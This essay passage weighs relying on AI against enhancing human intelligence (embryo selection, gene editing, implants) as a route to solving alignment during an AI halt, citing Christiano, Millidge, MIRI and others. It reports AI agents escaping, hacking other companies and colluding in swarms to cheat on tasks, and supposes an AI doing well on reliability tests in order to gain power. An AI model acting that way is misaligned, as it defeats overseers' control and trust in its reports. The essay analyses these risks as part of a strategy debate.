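Paul Christiano was for years the best-known defender of the view that AI would improve gradually. In 2018 he put the chance of a sudden jump to superintelligence at 30 percent. Four years later he said he might raise it to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would progress in mathematics. He lost the bet. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board.

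In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published on November 16, Christiano gives his current view as a private citizen. He thinks that without a slowdown there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He puts the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers proceed at full speed. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

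Yudkowsky and Soares reject that plan, and Christiano's own account of it is not reassuring. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise they could not slow down safely when something went wrong. He and MIRI both want a pause, though for different purposes and probably of very different lengths. If his forecast is even roughly right, enhancement cannot compete with AI labour unless governments impose a halt first, because enhanced researchers would take years or decades to arrive and the AI systems may be available next year.

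### What computer-checked proofs change

In 2026 AI proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, lets people confirm such results without relying on the AI that found them.

At least in mathematics, this counts against two of Bensinger's four possibilities, that the AI is stumped too and that it leads researchers visibly nowhere. It also casts doubt on the claim that an AI able to solve what defeats the best humans must already be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that alignment needs a more capable AI than mathematics does. But that would concede that, for a period, AI can do work beyond the best humans without taking over, as Shlegeris and MacAskill expected. The disagreement would then be about how long that period lasts and what people can get done in it.

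Success in mathematics does not rule out the other two possibilities, that an AI is confidently wrong or that it is working against its users. People can accept a computer-checked proof without trusting the AI's judgement or motives, as long as they trust the checking program and confirm that it checked the intended theorem. An invalid proof fails the check whether the AI was mistaken or dishonest.

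An alignment proposal has no such check, because nobody knows how to write down the theorem. It would have to state what people want precisely enough for a computer, and describe how a trained system behaves once it could seize power, a situation nobody can safely stage beforehand. AI can probably prove many useful results that computers can check. But somebody must still judge whether the assumptions hold for the actual machine, and a plausible mistake in that judgment looks just like a solution. Similarly, Patel says Christiano expects better ways of grading AI's work to help for the next few generations of models, which is well short of a permanent answer.

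That is a serious objection to relying on AI, but enhanced humans would not have a proof checker for alignment either. They too would have to get the first superintelligence right on the first try, and everyone else would have to trust their judgment. The best available test would be to give them hard problems whose answers others can verify, and to record how often they are right when they say they are sure. An AI could take the same test, but it might do well either because it is reliable or because it has worked out that doing well is how it gets more power. People could also deceive their examiners, but a large group with ordinary human motives is much less likely to keep that up for decades.

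AI's success in mathematics therefore weakens the claim that alignment research needs smarter humans for their insight, but barely affects the claim that it needs someone trustworthy to judge the answer. It also suggests that ordinary researchers could instead work through a long halt, using AI systems that governments do not allow to improve for everything a computer can check. Yudkowsky would object that the part nobody can check is the part ordinary researchers get wrong. If he is right, they would still need to be smarter, however much mathematics AI could do for them.

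## 2025–2026: Whether biological enhancement could work in time, and what critics fear

According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI looking for a way to keep AI from destroying humanity, then concluded that he was not smart enough to find one and that probably nobody is. So he now works on human enhancement, mostly genetic, and he wrote the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He hopes that some of the children selected for high intelligence will end the threat from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the first reason he gives for the strategy is that Yudkowsky recommends it, so his support is not independent evidence for it.

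### Choosing among embryos

The simplest genetic method is embryo selection, which parents in the United States can already buy. A clinic fertilises several eggs and reads each embryo's DNA, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ for implantation. The prediction adds up the tiny estimated effects of individual genetic variants. These estimates come from studies that compare the DNA and test results of very many people.

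Suppose a couple has ten embryos and a score that explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ. On average, the best-scoring embryo will beat one picked at random by

1.54 × 15 × √(0.10 / 2) ≈ 5 IQ points.

The formula uses 1.54 because the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The square root converts a share of the variance into a spread in IQ points. The variance is divided by two because the embryos are siblings, and siblings have only about half as much genetic variance among them as unrelated people do. The predictions for the ten embryos therefore have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and the highest prediction is, on average, 1.54 times that far above the mean.

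Ten percent may be too low. A commenter on the essay *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* put the currently usable genetic effects on IQ at roughly 20 percent, which would raise the gain to about 7 points. But that figure is rough, and the gain depends on how well a score tells siblings apart. A variant that is common in well-educated families can look as if it raises IQ when the real cause is upbringing, which doesn't help distinguish siblings because they share it. If half of the 20 percent came from such effects, the gain would fall back to 5 points.

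Having more embryos helps surprisingly little:

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 10% | Gain if it explains 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 11 points | 15 points |
| 1,000,000 | 16 points | 23 points |

Yudkowsky and Soares want people a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann. Neither man has a reliable IQ score, but a person who outscores all but one in a million has an IQ of about 171, which is 71 points above average. A single round of selection would give ordinary parents' children a far smaller gain than that. Exceptional parents start closer, although their children tend to fall partway back toward the average. Selection on a large scale could still matter, because raising everyone's IQ by 5 points would nearly triple the number of people who score above 145. But Yudkowsky and Soares think even today's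 best researchers are not good enough, so having more of them would not be enough for their plan.

### Repeated selection, editing and implants

Selecting embryos over several generations in the laboratory would produce larger gains than selecting once. Technicians would grow cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Gaining 70 points would take about fourteen rounds at 5 points each, or ten at 7. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection reduces genetic variation and soon produces embryos unlike anyone in the original studies.

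In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge surveyed the technology in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*. He reported that scientists can make eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not yet in humans. He thinks large-scale production would need artificial wombs, but he knew of no animal that had developed in one from fertilisation to birth. Reading embryos' DNA is the part closest to being ready. He warns that people who extrapolate to IQs of 300 or more assume the effects of genetic variants simply add up, however many are combined.

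Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of waiting for a lucky combination of genes. In the discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an entrepreneur whose company works on editing counted some 20,000 relevant variants and calculated that a person with all the favourable ones would have a predicted IQ of about 1,700. When others objected, the entrepreneur agreed that such a person might not be possible in any meaningful sense, because the birth canal and the body's energy supply set limits. Even an IQ of 300, the entrepreneur thought, might require other changes to human nature. The entrepreneur made the more practical claim that editing based on existing data could almost certainly produce someone with an IQ in the high 100s or low 200s.

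That is the range Yudkowsky and Soares need, but nobody has shown that it works. Millidge considers making many edits reliably at once a major unsolved problem. The entrepreneur thought the biggest bottleneck was turning an edited stem cell into an embryo, and said that a promising project to do this had stalled for lack of $4 million for primate tests.

Brain–computer interfaces would connect electronics to adults' brains, so nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. *We have to Upgrade* recommended them in 2023 as a neglected way to work on AI safety. One participant in the enhancement discussion hoped that an implant could add working memory. Another argued that any silicon that could make a person much smarter would itself be a powerful AI. The commenter who gave the 20 percent figure expects interfaces to take decades or longer to affect general intelligence.

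### Whether there is time

Millidge allows 15 to 30 years for the genetic technology to reach wide use and at least 20 more for the first children to grow up, since even prodigies have seldom made major contributions before their twenties. Including some years for the research itself, he estimates 40 to 50 years or more. However, he is considering something like an industry. He calculates that at $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars a year would produce ten million enhanced children annually. An alignment programme might need only a few thousand, whom surrogate mothers could carry. The gene-editing entrepreneur thought the technology might be ready in five to eight years. Adding 20 to 25 years for a child to become a researcher gives a total of 25 to 33 years.

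AI forecasts are far shorter. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows AI down, before a child conceived today would be walking. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

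Supporters of enhancement reply that this is why the halt has to come first. But the halt would have to last long enough for the children to grow up, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, does not seem to expect that. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview from May, he called an agreement a "stopgap" that might hold back frontier AI for 10 or 20 years. He did not think this type of agreement could work for 50, because people will keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power. Even the entrepreneur's optimistic schedule takes longer than 20 years. Enhancement would therefore require a longer halt than the one Bourgon describes, a way to enhance adults, or a start well before the halt begins.

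Starting early is more attractive for biological enhancement than for uploading, because work on how the brain computes could help AI developers directly, while it is hard to see what they would gain from a better way to grow eggs. One participant in the enhancement discussion could "barely see a route to a ban", let alone one that would stop reckless developers for ten or twenty years. The entrepreneur answered that it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for using it. The research therefore depends on a halt that may never come, but it costs little compared with what AI companies spend.

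### Whether smarter people would speed up AI

Many of the cleverest people alive already work on making AI more powerful, so having more such people might make AI arrive sooner. This worry hardly matters during an unrestricted race, because children born now would grow up too late to affect it, but it matters more during a halt. Bourgon thinks someone might one day need only a few brilliant ideas to build a very powerful AI on a handful of desktop computers, and enhancement is supposed to produce people who have such ideas.

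Benson-Tilsen offers several replies in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, beginning with the "reversal test" associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. He admits that this is not really a proof. The argument also concerns intelligence in general, whereas the dangerous period may be the few decades in which a small number of enhanced people live under a fragile ban.

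His better argument is that extra brainpower should help people working on alignment more than people who only want powerful AI. Building an AI that benefits humanity takes far more understanding than building one that wreaks havoc, just as surgery takes more than cutting someone open. People who only want powerful AI can also learn by trial and error, until one of their attempts kills everyone, while those who want a safe superintelligence may have only one try and so have to rely on theory.

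Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger, and he thinks a large group of obviously brighter people who all refused to build AGI would demoralise those who still wanted to. The record so far is not encouraging. In the May interview, Bourgon recalled that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wished he could go more slowly. Both men understood the danger but kept going because they expected their competitors to, and greater intelligence would not have changed that incentive.

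Finally, he argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI. That could make a ban easier to maintain, but only once enhancement was common, which would take longer than producing a first group of researchers.

### Whether enhanced people could be trusted

Yudkowsky and Soares think that enhanced people would have ordinary human motives. Millidge agrees, but this worries him because people want power and status. Some are sociopaths who can plot for years, and even decent people often behave worse once they have a great deal of power. He thinks that if society came to depend on millions of people far cleverer than everyone else, it would face much the same dangers as with AI, including extinction.

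He also thinks that humans are harder to align than AIs. Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning, control what it learns from, pause it, restore an earlier version and copy the one that behaves best, but nobody can do any of this to a person. Each enhanced child would be different, so the programme would have to succeed with each one separately. Geneticists could try to select for kindness as well as intelligence, but they would need to know how genes shape character in people unlike any who have lived, and each experiment would take about 20 years. He also asks whether anyone would lock up a tenth of a generation for life if they turned out to be brilliant sociopaths.

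*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies directly to Millidge, arguing that a slightly altered human, raised in a slightly altered society, will probably have slightly altered values, whereas an AI is a new kind of mind that developers create largely from scratch. The essay also argues that because biology is slow, governments would have decades to respond. Enhanced people would grow up in many different families and countries, with no company in control of them, and would need the same air and food as everyone else. Raising a person would remain expensive, so people of average ability would keep their jobs for a long time, which they might not if anyone could copy an AI cheaply.

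One commenter there would accept 1 percent of enhanced people being psychopaths, since the others could deal with them. That seems right for a large and varied population, but in a small team with the authority to build a superintelligence, the others might not be able to stop one gifted manipulator. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* adds that people can observe and steer changes in their own values, and can do so better than laboratories will be able to steer future AIs. This helps only with people who want to keep their current values.

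Millidge's list of controls looks less impressive after the summer of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents at OpenAI escaped, reached the internet, hacked other companies and worked together in swarms to cheat on their tasks. They add that the public learned the full extent only in August. The company could in principle have read, paused or restored any of those agents, but having these controls did not ensure that it used them in time.

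Millidge is describing millions of people with IQs of perhaps 300, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a modest improvement in a smaller group. Still, he has identified a real difficulty, because a smaller change gives more reason to expect ordinary human values but less reason to expect a solution to alignment. Nobody knows whether any level of enhancement would be enough to solve alignment without putting those values at risk.

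### The children

Children cannot consent to being selected or edited as embryos. This objection is fairly weak against selection, which determines which child is born but does not alter anyone. It is stronger against editing, because a particular child would live with any mistake. The children would also have no obligation to become alignment researchers. Some would choose other careers, so a programme that respected their freedom would need many more children than researchers.

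Enhancement might also harm the people who receive it. A participant in the enhancement discussion who had experienced psychosis said that strong analytical abilities had made the delusions far more elaborate and terrifying, and feared that a greater mind could suffer more. The gene-editing entrepreneur replied that mental illness generally becomes rarer as IQ rises, and that editing could also reduce the risk of many disorders. Breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors and badly damaged their health, which the entrepreneur blamed on the breeders' priorities. Parents would presumably care more about their children's health. However, the plan requires people outside the normal range of intelligence, which the mental illness statistics don't cover.

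Supporters answer the objection about unequal access in more detail than any other. The commenter who gave the 20 percent figure doubts that humanity would split into a clever caste and a stupid one within a few generations. He or she expects clinics to adopt the technology slowly and in public view, and the procedures to become inexpensive. Some parents would use it only against disease and others to raise IQ a little or a lot, and the groups would overlap because genes leave so much to chance. Low prices are plausible for mass use, but the first effective version will probably be scarce, and a programme to produce a few thousand exceptional researchers is unequal by design. Benson-Tilsen himself claims that enhancement would spread power more evenly only if it is widely available.

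On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement raises ethical problems and weigh them against human extinction. They also think modest enhancement would be good for people even if AI were no threat. Someone who rejects their estimate of the danger could still accept the second argument, but it would not be a reason to hurry.

### Whether enhancement costs the halt allies

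Yudkowsky and colleagues note in their anniversary post that the book has drawn praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. A coalition that broad is bound to include people who are horrified by designing children. The book's website therefore tells people who dislike enhancement that "we can still shake hands with you on shutting down frontier AI development" and argue about the rest later.

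That should satisfy most allies for now, but the question is harder to put off for decades. If the children need 25 years or more and the halt may last only 20, there is no time to wait for the argument to be settled.

Bourgon made the tension clearer, apparently without meaning to. He argued that a ban on superintelligence need not lead to a police state, and pointed to the taboo on making changes to human genes that children would inherit. Tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, he said, yet hardly anyone does, because colleagues shun those who try and funders drop them. He wants a similar taboo to protect the ban. But Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to use the time a ban provides to enhance human intelligence, which would probably require breaking the taboo he uses as a model.

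### Where MIRI and Bensinger stand in 2026

Enhancement still appears on the book's website, but MIRI is not campaigning for it. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI described a communications team and a governance team, both working to stop the race. In May 2026, Bourgon described MIRI's draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would move AI chips into monitored data centres and forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit many existing models exceed. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. He said humanity would "still have to figure out what we do with that time", and he did not propose making people smarter. He still hopes somebody will eventually build a superintelligence that works out what people would want if they were wiser and had longer to think.

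The anniversary post in September called for "all hands on deck". In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, *Do Not Accept*, to tell the public about the risk of extinction. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) complained that the advertisement neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would be dangerous. The campaign has little room for its main argument, so it is poorly suited to introducing genetic engineering.

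Bensinger has also focused on the halt, as in the June newsletter he wrote with Horowitz Friedman. In 2024 he supported enhancement alongside a pause, but he has left most of the public argument for enhancement to Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen.
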